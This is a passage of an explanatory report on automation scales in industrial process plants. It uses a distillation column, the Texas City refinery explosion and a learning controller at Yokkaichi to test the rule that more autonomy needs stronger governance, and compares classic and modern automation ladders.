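# Levels of automation in industrial plants, and the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance

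## How a process plant is controlled and what a level of automation is

A level of automation describes how people and machines divide the work, on a scale that runs from manual work to operation without people. Engineers have drawn up many such scales, or automation ladders, for factories, cars, nuclear plants and, most recently, AI software. Companies and regulators use them to decide how much oversight a system gets. Whether the scales suit this purpose depends on what a plant's automatic equipment does and what it leaves to people.

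A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, makes its product by heating, mixing, reacting and separating materials. One piece of equipment, the distillation column, can illustrate every layer of control.

### The column and its control loops

A distillation column is a tall vessel with stacked trays that separates liquids with different boiling points. The feed enters partway up. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises through the trays. By the top, it consists mostly of the component that boils most easily. A condenser turns that vapour back into liquid. Part of the liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. The heavier component, which boils less easily, leaves at the bottom.

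King, in *Practical Process Control Part 24*, works through a column that splits propane from butane. The feed is 45% propane. The top product must be at least 95% propane, and the bottom product may contain no more than 10%. Write F for the feed flow, D for the top product and B for the bottom product. Everything that enters must leave, so F = D + B, and the same holds for the propane alone, so 0.45F = 0.95D + 0.10B. Eliminating B gives

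D/F = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

To meet both targets exactly, 41% of the feed has to leave at the top. Anything from 39% to 47% can work, because a product purer than its specification still sells. But with too little reflux and steam, the same column can draw off exactly 41% and still miss both targets, with 75% propane at the top and 24% at the bottom. Purity depends on several flows at once, and a change in the feed upsets all of them.

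Control loops hold those flows steady. As NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor measures some property of the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator, usually a valve, makes the correction. One loop on the column reads the pressure. If the pressure rises above its set point, the controller opens the cooling-water valve, more vapour condenses, and the pressure falls. Most such controllers are PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, which calculate the correction from the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

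*Control Schemes for Distillation Columns*, a set of university lecture notes by Courtemanche, lists five control loops for a simple column. The first holds the pressure, and the second reads the temperature on a chosen tray and adjusts the flow of top product. The third changes the reflux to hold the level in the drum that collects the condensed liquid. The fourth holds the steam flow, and the fifth changes the flow of bottom product to hold the liquid level in the base of the column. In the two level loops, the controller can send a set point to a second controller, which controls the flow, instead of moving a valve itself, so even in this simple scheme some set points can come from machines.

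None of the five loops measures purity. They use tray temperature as a substitute, because at a given pressure the boiling temperature of a two-part mixture depends on its composition, and a thermometer is cheaper and quicker than a chemical analyser. With more than two components, temperature and pressure no longer determine composition. Riggs, writing for the teaching site Control Guru, therefore calls it essential to correct the temperature set point using an analyser or periodic laboratory tests. Without that correction, a loop can hold the temperature at its set point while the product drifts off target, because the loop doesn't measure the product's composition.

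The loops also disturb one another. When the feed rate changes, a temperature controller low in the column adjusts the heat and keeps the bottom product almost constant, but King shows that this greatly increases the swing in the top product unless the reflux changes too. A common remedy is to adjust both heat and reflux automatically in proportion to the feed. Plants often install only one of these adjustments, or an operator switches one off, and the column then deviates substantially further from the right ratio than it would with neither. Adding an automatic function can therefore make the product worse, which is a first reason to be cautious about scales that assign higher levels to more automation.

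### The control room and the written procedure

In a modern plant, a distributed control system connects the control loops. A central computer sends set points to controllers near the equipment and collects their readings. Operators watch the values and alarms on screens in a control room and change set points when production needs it. They can also take a loop out of automatic and position its valve themselves. This is called supervisory control, because a person sets goals and watches while a computer runs the loops. It lets each operator handle more of the plant. According to Control Design's *The 6 levels of industrial autonomy* (2021), the change from wall panels to digital systems in the 1980s let plants expand one operator's responsibilities by as much as three times.

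Control loops maintain steady running. Starting up, shutting down and switching products are sequences of steps, and many plants rely on a crew and written procedures to carry them out. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which began with an overfilled distillation column, shows how much can depend on those procedures. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the day in detail. The column was 170 feet tall, and one board operator monitored three process units, including the column, from a central control room. In normal running, an automatic loop controlled the level in the base, as in the five-loop scheme. On 23 March, the crew was restarting the column after a month of maintenance.

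The procedure called for filling the column to an instrument reading of 50%, with the bottom valve under automatic control. The night shift filled it to 99%, a common practice because the level tended to drop during start-up and an empty base could damage equipment. In the morning the board operator understood that he was not to send the bottom product to storage, so he kept the valve shut. Feed then ran in for about three hours before any product left the bottom. The level instrument covered only the lowest nine feet of the column and was also reading wrongly. Shortly after one o'clock it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had never sounded. The column overflowed through its relief valves, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. A supervisor had initialled the alarm and instrument checks as complete after telling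 the technicians there was no time to finish them.

A program can carry out the steps of such a procedure in order, check that each condition holds before going on, and pause where a person must decide. Control Design lists product changes that staff make from experience and a written procedure among the manual work that owners should look at first. Plants already routinely use one part of this approach, the interlock, which blocks a start-up unless certain conditions hold. At Texas City, a program could have blocked the feed while the bottom valve was shut, but only if someone had thought to include that condition.

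### Advanced control, and a controller that learned

Advanced process control sits above the loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new set points to the loops as conditions change. On the propane column, it could adjust reflux and steam together when the feed rises, so that the column runs closer to the purity limit without crossing it. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says advanced process control has trouble with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes to the machinery. Yokogawa sells an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out these weaknesses.

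A column in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature upset the column so much that neither ordinary loops nor advanced control could manage two of its valves, so operators set them by hand. As an alternative, Yokogawa trained an algorithm on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good results. Before the algorithm moved the valves directly, engineers compared its choices with past operating data, and operators then typed its suggestions into the control system themselves. The algorithm ran for 35 days in early 2022 with people monitoring it and, according to the company, essentially no intervention. The plant formally adopted it after almost a year on the column, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than the earlier manual operation. These figures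 come from the vendor and its customer.

The operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it at any time and return to normal control. Yokogawa offers the technology in three forms, from most to least automated: an AI that moves valves, one that enters set points for existing loops, and one that only proposes set points to an operator.

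### The separate safety system

A safety instrumented system exists only to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. NIST notes that it is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two exchange data. Engineers specify how reliable each safety function must be using a safety integrity level from 1 to 4.

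The Texas City column had alarms and relief valves but no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level. It relied on the crew and the procedure to prevent overfilling. The CSB cites an industry ranking that puts procedures last among safeguards because they depend on people who may be busy, stressed or tired. BP also had an operating envelope for the unit, which is the set of limits within which it was supposed to run. The envelope had no upper limit for the liquid level in this column, so earlier start-ups with too much liquid had never counted as violations.

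Loops correct small deviations and the safety system stops the plant, but choosing the best response to a failed pump or a fouled condenser is ordinarily the operator's job. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated reactor and column with eight loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety functions. The plant stopped in 18 of their 20 fault scenarios when no AI intervened. They then put AI agents in the operator's place, above the loops and with no authority to bypass the safety functions.

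### Two things that both have numbered levels

Plant engineers also use the word "level" in a second, unrelated sense. The ISA-95 standard, which the International Society of Automation developed from the late 1990s to connect business software with control systems, sorts a company's equipment and activities into levels 0 to 4. The table lists the levels from *ISA-95 Framework* next to Control Design's ladder.

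| Number | Equipment hierarchy (ISA-95) | Automation ladder (Control Design) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process: liquid and vapour in the column | – |
| 1 | Sensing and manipulating: thermometers, valves | Manual or semi-manual operations |
| 2 | Monitoring and controlling: loops, operator screens | Controlled and optimized operations |
| 3 | Workflow: what to make today, in what order | Intelligent operations |
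| 4 | Business systems: orders, purchasing, accounts | Remote operations |
| 5 | – | Resilient operations |
| 6 | – | Autonomous operations |

The hierarchy shows a device's position and roughly how fast it works, from milliseconds at the bottom to days near the top. Network engineers use it to place firewalls. For the similar Purdue model, NIST advises that level 4 devices should not communicate directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. The hierarchy does not show whether a person or the system makes the decisions. An accounting server at level 4 is no more autonomous than a valve at level 1. When an operator switches control of the liquid level in the column's base from manual to automatic, the plant moves up the automation ladder a little, but every device stays at the same level of the hierarchy.

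### Automation, autonomy and the rule

Nuclear regulation draws the clearest line between automation and autonomy. A footnote in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 describes automation as action on a specific task according to predefined rules. Its example is a reactor protection system, which trips when a measurement passes a set limit. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data about the system determines when to act and what to do. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, instead emphasizes that autonomy lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

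The two definitions differ slightly, since the first concerns where the rule came from and the second concerns what the system can cope with. The Yokkaichi controller fits the first because it learned its behaviour in training, but it fits the second only "to a certain extent", in Yokogawa's words. Advanced process control is harder to place, because engineers write the model and the objective but not the individual moves. A workable distinction is that automation means a machine acting on a set task by rules fixed in advance, while autonomy means a machine choosing its action in situations that its designers did not program one by one. By this distinction, removing the person does not by itself create autonomy. For example, a safety trip acts with nobody between the sensor and the valve, but it is not autonomous because it does not choose its action.

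An AI agent is further along the scale of automation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) defines it as a computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts to achieve goals. In the narrower sense that matters for plants, an agent uses tools to carry out several steps and can change its plan along the way. Unlike the Yokkaichi controller, which turns readings into valve positions, the systems that Vyas and Mercangöz tested are agents in this sense because they diagnose a fault, look up equipment and plan a recovery.

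Governance consists of the approvals, limits, monitoring, records and tests an organisation applies to such a system, along with a named person who is accountable for it. For the column, governance determines who may change a set point, who approves a start-up and who tests the trip.

This report examines the rule that the more autonomy a system has, the stronger its governance must be. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) states the rule almost in those words for companies' in-house AI agents, and Zheng and colleagues ask for stronger justification and safeguards as an organisation permits more independence. The NRC says only that higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny".

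A plant's level of automation may not measure its risk. At Texas City, a person controlled the critical valve, which puts that start-up near the bottom of any scale of automation, yet 15 people died. Lee and White plot the significance of a failure on a separate axis from autonomy, which allows for one to be high while the other is low.

A system may not have a single level of automation. One column can have loops in automatic, a start-up that people perform by hand and a safety trip that acts without human approval. According to Control Design, a plant may run some operations manually while other equipment works largely on its own. In the mining prototype that *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes, the AI can suggest, act after approval or act alone within bounds, and its owner chooses among these separately for each agent and each class of situation. Any single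 level assigned to that mine would have to summarize all these settings.

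## What the classic scales rank, from machines to decisions

The automation scales that companies and regulators use today borrow from older scales that were not designed to determine how much oversight a system needs. A business researcher in the 1950s wanted to know whether automatic machines require more skilled workers. Engineers in the 1970s were dividing work between an underwater robot and its operator. Later researchers wanted to help designers choose what to automate. Each group ranked what was relevant to its own question, so the same distillation column can rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

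### Bright's seventeen levels of mechanization

James Bright of the Harvard Business School began studying highly automated factories in 1954, when talk of the "automatic factory" was common. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation*, Bright (1957) argued that no such factory exists and that there are only degrees of automation. He measured them with the mechanization profile, which he had published in an engineering magazine in 1956. An analyst lists every operation on a production line in order, from raw material to finished goods, and gives each its own level. The levels form a line that rises and falls across a chart, with no single number for the factory.

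The encyclopedia article *Automation* (2018), which describes industry in the 1960s, shows why such a profile is needed. A mill for seamless steel pipe, which one author had presented as an example of the automatic factory, was a chain of electrical, pneumatic and mechanical devices that moved steel through the process faster. The new line still needed 9 workers, down from 20, but it quadrupled output, so each worker produced almost nine times as much. According to the article, Bright made the most careful attempt until then to define automation, gave up, and divided production technology into 17 levels instead.

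Bright set out the full scale in his 1958 book *Automation and Management*. For each level he asked how the machine supplements the worker's muscles, mental processes, judgement and control. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) reprints Bright's chart of the levels, which groups them by where control comes from.

| Levels | Source of control | What the machine does, from lowest to highest |
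|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | 1: none, bare hands; 2: hand tool; 3: powered hand tool; 4: power tool under hand control |
| 5–8 | A pattern fixed in advance | 5: repeats one fixed cycle; 6: runs a set sequence of functions; 7: works under remote control; 8: starts when the workpiece arrives |
| 9–11 | A measurement that the machine reports | 9: measures the work; 10: signals when a chosen value occurs; 11: records performance |
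| 12–17 | A measurement that changes what the machine does | 12: changes speed, position or direction; 13: rejects or diverts items; 14: identifies and selects the right action; 15: corrects itself after the operation; 16: corrects itself during the operation; 17: anticipates what is needed and adjusts |

Braverman's examples help show where the boundaries fall. A washing machine is at level 6 of 17 because it runs through its built-in steps whatever state the clothes are in. A counter on a printing press is at level 10 if it rings a bell when the chosen number of sheets has gone through, and at level 12 if it stops the press, although the counting is identical. The flyball governor on a steam engine is at level 16 because it corrects a running engine. Its weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the throttle.

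Bright's levels depend on the source of control and little on how modern or complicated a machine is, so a purely mechanical device from the age of steam ranks near the top. Braverman makes the same point with the typewriter. Despite the long mechanical development between the first models and the electric ones of his day, the typist guides both in the same way.

### What happened to the worker

Bright studied how rising levels affected workers. He charted thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, a fertilizer works and a small oil refinery. He wrote that he was "startled" to find that automatic machinery raised skill requirements far less than many people assumed, and to find more evidence that it lowered them.

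Bright's best-known result is a hump-shaped curve of the skill workers need at each level. Skill rises over levels 1 to 4. A metalworker with a file needs dexterity, and one with a power tool must also know how to adjust and direct it, so he becomes a machinist. At levels 5 to 8 the machine follows its own fixed path. Some skills still grow, but the total begins to fall, and the job often needs only an operator who can feed in work and inspect it. Most skills decline at levels 9 to 11. At the top six levels the operator, if there still is one, becomes "a sort of watchman", and almost every entry in his chart of the worker's contribution is nil or close to it.

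Responsibility and education were the exceptions, and Bright's entries for them were less definite. The uncertainty about responsibility matters for governance because someone who contributes no skill and makes no decisions during normal operation may still be accountable for the result.

Bright found that some skill reappeared in maintenance, where it seemed most likely to, but less than people expected. One plant had 700 maintenance workers, 80 of them electricians, but its engineer needed only three or four competent electronics repairers on each shift. In the most automatic small refinery in the United States in 1954, maintenance staff made up 21% of the workforce, against 50 to 60% in conventional refineries. Bright advised managers to stop demanding more education than a job needs, because this raised labour costs and bred resentment.

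Bright's hump-shaped curve is his own summary of thirteen leading plants. He tested his conclusions on several hundred industrialists and reported little disagreement except over maintenance. But Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, point out that he had no method for weighing one skill against another, which any overall curve requires. The right-hand end of the curve is also partly true by definition. Bright wrote that a truly automatic machine needs no human help "for its normal functioning", so a worker's contribution to normal functioning must be close to nothing. The start-up at Texas City was not normal functioning in this sense, and a curve based on steady running gives little idea of what an operator has to know during such a start-up.

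### Braverman's use of Bright

Harry Braverman worked as a coppersmith and in steel fabrication before he became a publisher and Marxist writer. Bright had looked at skill entirely from management's side, but Braverman took Bright's findings as some of his main evidence that employers use machinery to strip workers of knowledge and control.

Braverman also asked where control goes when the worker loses it, a question Bright's levels leave open. He answered that it passes to a device that management controls from outside the process. His clearest example is the moving assembly line, which is a very simple machine, but whoever sets its speed decides how fast everyone works. Similarly, when the column's operator no longer chooses the reflux flow, someone else has chosen the set point, the control rule and the limits, and that person may work in an engineering office or for a supplier. Assigning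 responsibility requires finding out who that person is, which can't be determined from the level of automation.

Braverman also cited an example from the French sociologist Georges Friedmann. At a coal-tar works in Lyons in 1949, continuous distillation with more numerous and more sensitive measuring devices had cut the time needed to train a good distiller from about six months to three weeks.

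The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward did not accept that such jobs had become simple. She argued that plant operators have a less visible skill, because they must continuously take in a great deal of information and act on it. She wrote that nobody outside their own firm formally recognized them as skilled, so companies had to recruit them as semi-skilled workers at comparatively low pay. Braverman scornfully replied that real skill would earn more, and in June 1971 the top class of American chemical operator earned less on average than the lowest class of maintenance mechanic. But pay is poor evidence of skill here. Woodward also reported that several firms struggled to find and keep good enough people at that wage, which would be surprising if almost anyone could do the work.

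Adler and Borys tried to settle the wider argument with 1980 US census data on 20.3 million manufacturing employees. They measured mechanization by the value of equipment per worker and the type of production process, and compared it with official ratings of what each occupation demands. Some demands were higher in more mechanized industries and others were lower. When they weighted each demand by how much employers paid for it, more mechanized industries required slightly more skill overall.

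This counts against a general claim that machinery degrades work, but it does not test Bright's hump, because an industry can own expensive equipment that workers steer by hand and the data cover only one year. On the present evidence, Bright's scale helps show where control comes from but does not reliably predict what kind of workers a plant will need.

### Ten ways to divide one decision

Twenty years after Bright's book, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shifted the focus from machines to decisions. Their report for the US Navy, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person steers from a distance. Divers were nearing the greatest depths at which they could work. Many underwater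 jobs differ every time, so a fixed program could not do them, and no robot of the day could do them alone. The practical course was to give the vehicle a computer and divide the work between the computer and the operator.

One system at the same laboratory let an operator teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, it let go and began again. After the lesson, the operator could run the whole routine with a single button and take over at any moment. Bright's chart was not designed to show which choices the computer makes in such a system, or what the operator learns about them.

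Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version in common use, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the computer does | Who settles the choice | When the person hears of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person | The person carries it out |
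| 2 | Lists all the options | Person | The person carries it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person | The person carries it out |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Person | The person carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Person | Beforehand |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time | Computer, subject to veto | Beforehand, for a limited time |
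| 7 | Acts, then reports | Computer | Afterwards, always |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Computer | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program calls for it | Computer | Afterwards, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, disregarding the person | Computer | No guarantee |

When the feed rate to the propane column rises, the reflux flow needs a new value. At level 3, the operator sees a few possible values and picks one. At level 4, the screen recommends one value, and the operator types it in or ignores it. At level 5, the operator can put the recommended value into effect with a single click. At level 6, the change goes through after, say, two minutes unless the operator cancels it. From level 7 upwards, the system changes the flow without waiting for the operator, and the levels differ only in whether it sends a message every time, only on request, only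 when programmed to, or never.

The software could calculate the same reflux value at every level from 4 to 10. The levels differ in who has to act before the value takes effect, and in who finds out afterward. Levels 2 to 4 differ only in how far the computer narrows the list of options. If an operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, the change is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6. The computer has the same power over the column at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in whether the operator is told, so a plant could move from 9 down to 7 by adding a line to the event log.

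This scale complicates the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance, because approvals, vetoes and reports are forms of governance and also define the levels. Suppose a company decides that its reflux controller, which is at level 7, needs stronger control, and requires an operator to approve each move. That requirement lowers the controller to level 5 instead of matching governance to level 7. If a system is to stay at level 7, stronger governance has to come from measures that the ten levels don't cover, such as limits on how far the reflux may move, tests before use, or a named person who answers for the outcome.

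The scale also does not measure whether operators can stop a system once it has begun to act. A controller they can switch off at any time, like the one at Yokkaichi, gets the same number as one they cannot switch off, provided both report their actions in the same way.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Before anyone chooses a reflux flow, something has to measure the column and someone has to interpret the measurements. The ten levels mostly cover what happens after these steps. In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists who studied how people work with machines, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, divided any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each.

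On the column, a thermometer that sends its reading to the control room automates information acquisition, while a laboratory sample that a technician collects by hand does not. Analysis includes estimating product purity from tray temperature and pressure, and working out that a condenser has fouled. Selection means choosing a new valve position or set point. Action means moving the valve, which may be done by a motor or by a person turning a handwheel.

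On this model, automation in the Texas City start-up looks very uneven across the stages. Acquisition was automatic, since the instrument sent its own reading to the screen. Analysis and selection were almost entirely manual, because the board operator had to work out how full the column was and decide whether to open the bottom valve. Action was largely automatic, in that valves moved on command. A program that compared the feed with the flow leaving the bottom would have raised the level of automation only at the analysis stage. After three hours of feed and no outflow, it would have shown that the column was filling up.

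Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model for designers who have to decide which functions to automate and how far. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, then considers how it will affect the people who work with the system. This is the primary test, and the usual concerns are mental workload, awareness of what is going on, too much trust in the machine, and loss of practised skill. If the levels fail, the designer changes them and checks again. If they pass, a secondary test covers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and the designer may have to change the levels again.

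To see what the secondary test adds, suppose a program makes four decisions a day and gets one in 500 wrong, so it errs about every 125 days. If it adjusts the reflux in steady running, a mistake may produce some impure propane that the plant can distil again, and an owner might let it act without approval. If it decides when to admit feed during a start-up, a mistake every four months could overfill the column. The program is equally reliable in both jobs, but the reasonable level of automation differs because a mistake during start-up can do more harm.

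Neither Bright's levels nor the ten-level list allows for this comparison, or even for an automatic function that works badly. The faulty instrument at Texas City would get the same level of automation as one that read correctly, and only the reliability check would distinguish them.

Parasuraman and colleagues present their model as an objective basis for choosing levels of automation, but the procedure is a set of considerations with no formula for weighing one against another. Two competent designers could follow it and design different plants. They would also consider the consequences of a mistake last. That order suits a display or an advisory system, whose quality depends on its effect on the user, but it is strange for equipment that can explode.

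### Physical and cognitive automation in factories

Frohm, Lindström and colleagues, manufacturing researchers in Sweden, reviewed definitions of automation from several fields in *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (2008). They concluded that describing a factory's automation takes two variables, each with seven steps. Physical automation concerns who or what supplies the force and movement, while cognitive automation concerns who or what supplies the information and control.

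| Step | Physical | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muscle power alone | The worker relies on experience |
| 2 | Simple hand tool, such as a screwdriver | The worker receives an order saying what to do |
| 3 | Adjustable hand tool, such as an adjustable spanner | The worker receives instructions saying how to do it |
| 4 | Powered hand tool | The system checks an action before it goes ahead |
| 5 | Machine built for one task | The system alerts the worker, for example by an alarm |
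| 6 | Machine that can switch between tasks | The system steps in and corrects, as a thermostat does |
| 7 | Fully automatic | Fully automatic |

The physical column resembles the lower half of Bright's chart, and the cognitive column covers some of the same ground as the ten-level list. Separate columns can show that one job is more automated than another physically but less automated cognitively, which a single scale would blur. An assembler with an ordinary screwdriver may follow a screen that shows each screw in order (physical step 2, cognitive step 3), while the operator of a large press may run it purely from experience (physical step 5, cognitive step 1).

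Frohm (2008), in *Levels of Automation in Production Systems*, starts from research that linked more automation to production disturbances when something unforeseen happens, partly because operators cannot always interpret the situation from the information they get. He developed the two scales, and a method called DYNAMO for measuring production systems with them, through seven case studies and a survey of Swedish industry. Fasth (2012), in *Quantifying Levels of Automation*, extended this work to assembly plants that make small batches of many variants. Seven steps on each scale give 49 combinations. She aimed to help a company find the most advantageous one for its kind of production, and oversight was not her purpose either. The highest combination isn't automatically the best, and the choice depends on cost, time and flexibility.

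### Attempts to merge the scales

By 2016 there were enough of these schemes that Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen published a review comparing them, *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years*. A2I2's *Automation framework* (2018), from an applied AI institute at Deakin University in Australia, reproduces a combined list from the literature that runs up to level 18, describes it as overwhelming, and turns to the eight levels that Vagia and colleagues proposed in its place. The first level is manual control. At the second the computer proposes decisions, at the third the person selects one, and at the fourth the computer selects. At the next three levels the computer also acts. It always informs the person at level five, does so on request at level six, and decides whether to do so at level seven. The eighth level is autonomous control.

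The merged scale resembles the ten-level list. It still ranks who makes a single decision and who is told about it, and three of its eight levels again differ only in reporting. It leaves out Bright's measuring machines and Frohm's hand tools. A general scale like this is easier to use, but it became general by ranking only one of the things that earlier authors had ranked.

Ruscio and colleagues divide the existing schemes into those with a single scale from manual to automatic and those in which an analyst first picks the stage of the task and then the level within it. The stages may be the four defined by Parasuraman and colleagues or the military sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whether a single scale can ever be enough is disputed. Anyone interpreting a plant's automation level first needs to know which scheme was used to assign it.

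### The column on every scale

The table places five functions of a distillation column on each scale. Some placements are matters of judgement, and another engineer might move a few by one step.

| Function | Bright (1–17) | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | Four stages: acquire, analyse, select, act | Frohm and colleagues: physical, cognitive (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure loop with an alarm | 16 | 8 or 9 | High, high, high, high | 5, 6 |
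| Safety trip that always reports | 12 | 7 | High, high, high, high | 5, 6 |
| AI that moves valves and reports each move | 16 | 7 | High, high, high, high | 5, 6 |
| AI that proposes set points | 10 | 4 | High, high, medium, low | 5, 2 |
| Start-up from the control room with a written procedure | 7 | 1 | High, low, low, high | 5, 3 |

The scales' rankings differ most for the start-up. It is at the bottom of the ten-level list, because a person makes every decision. It is at 7 on Bright's chart, above every job that a worker does with tools, because powered equipment does the physical work under remote control. Frohm's physical scale is informative in an assembly hall, but it barely distinguishes the five refinery cases in the table, because pumps, valves and gravity move the liquid in all of them.

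The AI adviser ranks low on both scales, although it is sophisticated software. It reaches only 10 on Bright's chart because it only signals. On Frohm's cognitive scale, it ranks below the written start-up procedure because it gives the operator a value to enter, while the procedure explains how to do the job. An adviser may well need less oversight than a controller, but a company that based oversight on these rankings would oversee the adviser less than the pressure loop, a far simpler device whose behaviour engineers understand thoroughly.

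The pressure loop and the Yokkaichi AI that moves valves rank equally on three of the scales. The loop ranks higher on the ten-level list, because operators learn what it has done only when they look or when an alarm sounds, while the AI reports each move. An engineer chose the loop's rule and tuned it by hand, whereas the AI learned its behaviour in training. None of the classic scales has a level for this difference, which separates automation from autonomy.

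## How a process plant is given a level

Refineries and chemical companies now use scales that give a level to a process unit or a whole plant, rather than to a machine, as Bright did, or to a single decision, as Sheridan and Verplank did. Most of these scales run from 0 to 5. Plant owners' associations, equipment suppliers and a consulting firm have drawn them up since 2016, mainly to help owners plan how to run their plants with less human intervention.

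### Remote operation and NAMUR's three levels

In 2016 NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, issued a recommendation called NE 161, "Remote Operation Basics". It suggested three levels of autonomy, according to *Achieving Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer), but was mainly about running a plant from a distance. NAMUR's *NE 161 is newly published* (2016) gives the motives as productivity, flexible production, demographic change and the availability of experts. It cites unstaffed offshore platforms and wastewater plants without a night shift as evidence that the goal is achievable.

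Shell had gone a long way in this direction at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *Overcoming Limits in Process Automation*, John Hofland of Shell told NAMUR's 2016 assembly that two people operated the field's 29 production clusters. The clusters normally ran with nobody on site, all routine jobs were automatic, and staff could plan maintenance in advance. Michael Krauss of BASF told the same meeting that companies make this change gradually, altering their shift patterns late in the project and giving up the night shift last.

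Remote operation changes where people work, but it doesn't have to change who makes the decisions, as autonomy does. An operator can move to an office 100 km away and still set every valve. In practice the two tend to go together, since two people can't make every decision for 29 clusters, and NAMUR came to treat them as one subject. When it revised NE 161 in 2019, it changed the title to "Remote and Autonomous Operation Basics". The other changes listed in NAMUR's *NE 161 has been revised* (2019) are separate German and English versions, language edits, newer references and an update on security. The abstract still discusses only remote operation.

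### Levels borrowed from the self-driving car

The six-level ladders are modelled on one from the car industry. Wiese quotes the US road-safety agency's version in *The road from automation to autonomous systems*. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car sometimes helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both at once while the driver pays full attention. At level 3 the car does all the driving in some circumstances, but the person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 the person need not pay attention in those circumstances, and at level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere.

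Gamer and Isaksson, researchers at the engineering company ABB, adapted this scheme for industry. They published their version in 2018 as an opinion piece, *Autonomous systems*, presented a longer version at a 2019 conference, and expanded it with colleagues into a journal article in 2020. Their levels combine how much of the task the system covers with what role is left for the person. A ship's autopilot that follows a set route at the captain's request is at level 2, and the captain remains fully responsible. A robot that places explosives in a mine is at level 3 if a remote operator confirms its proposed solutions or takes over in exceptional situations. A ship that docks itself, with the captain at most supervising, is at level 4. They draw the main dividing line between levels 2 and 3, where the person goes from being in active control at all times to having a passive role at most.

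Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The autonomous industrial plant* that a plant has many people doing different jobs, while a car has one driver. They argue that self-driving cars are mainly meant to replace the driver, whereas a plant owner may want better yield, purer product, lower energy costs or safety. They add that a plant's engineering and operation can be at different levels, and that within operation the control room, field work, maintenance and planning may each need a separate level. However, plants are fenced off and their staff have safety training, so Isaksson and Gamer (2024), in *Autonomous systems – five years on*, think some industrial uses could reach level 4 or 5 on a wide scale before cars do.

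Wiese, also at ABB, matched each car level directly to plant operation. A single control loop resembles driver assistance, at level 1. A plant where operators watch their screens and step in when an alarm sounds is at level 2, and most plants run this way. A continuous plant with only a handful of service staff on site is roughly at level 3. Start-up is at level 0, because people control everything. By this reading, a distillation column like the one at Texas City drops from level 2 to level 0 whenever a crew restarts it.

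Even within ABB, the same plant can get different levels. Gamer and Isaksson's level 0, which means no autonomy, can include extensive low-level automation. A plant full of ordinary control loops may therefore be at level 0 on their scale, while Wiese would put it at level 2.

### The ladders of ARC, Yokogawa and the plant owners

The most widely used scale comes from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research and consulting firm, which published it in 2020. ARC explains the levels mostly by example. Ordinary control loops are level 2. A labelling machine at level 2 puts a label on every bottle that passes, and at level 3 it also recognises half-empty bottles and pushes them off the line. At level 4, the system detects that a pump is about to fail, switches to a standby pump and notifies people of both events. People then repair the pump and return the system to its autonomous state. ARC's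 example of level 5 is driverless mine trucks.

ARC calls level 4 the first level of true autonomy, but engineers could write the switch to a standby pump as a fixed rule. The switch would then count as automation under the distinction between automation and autonomy used here.

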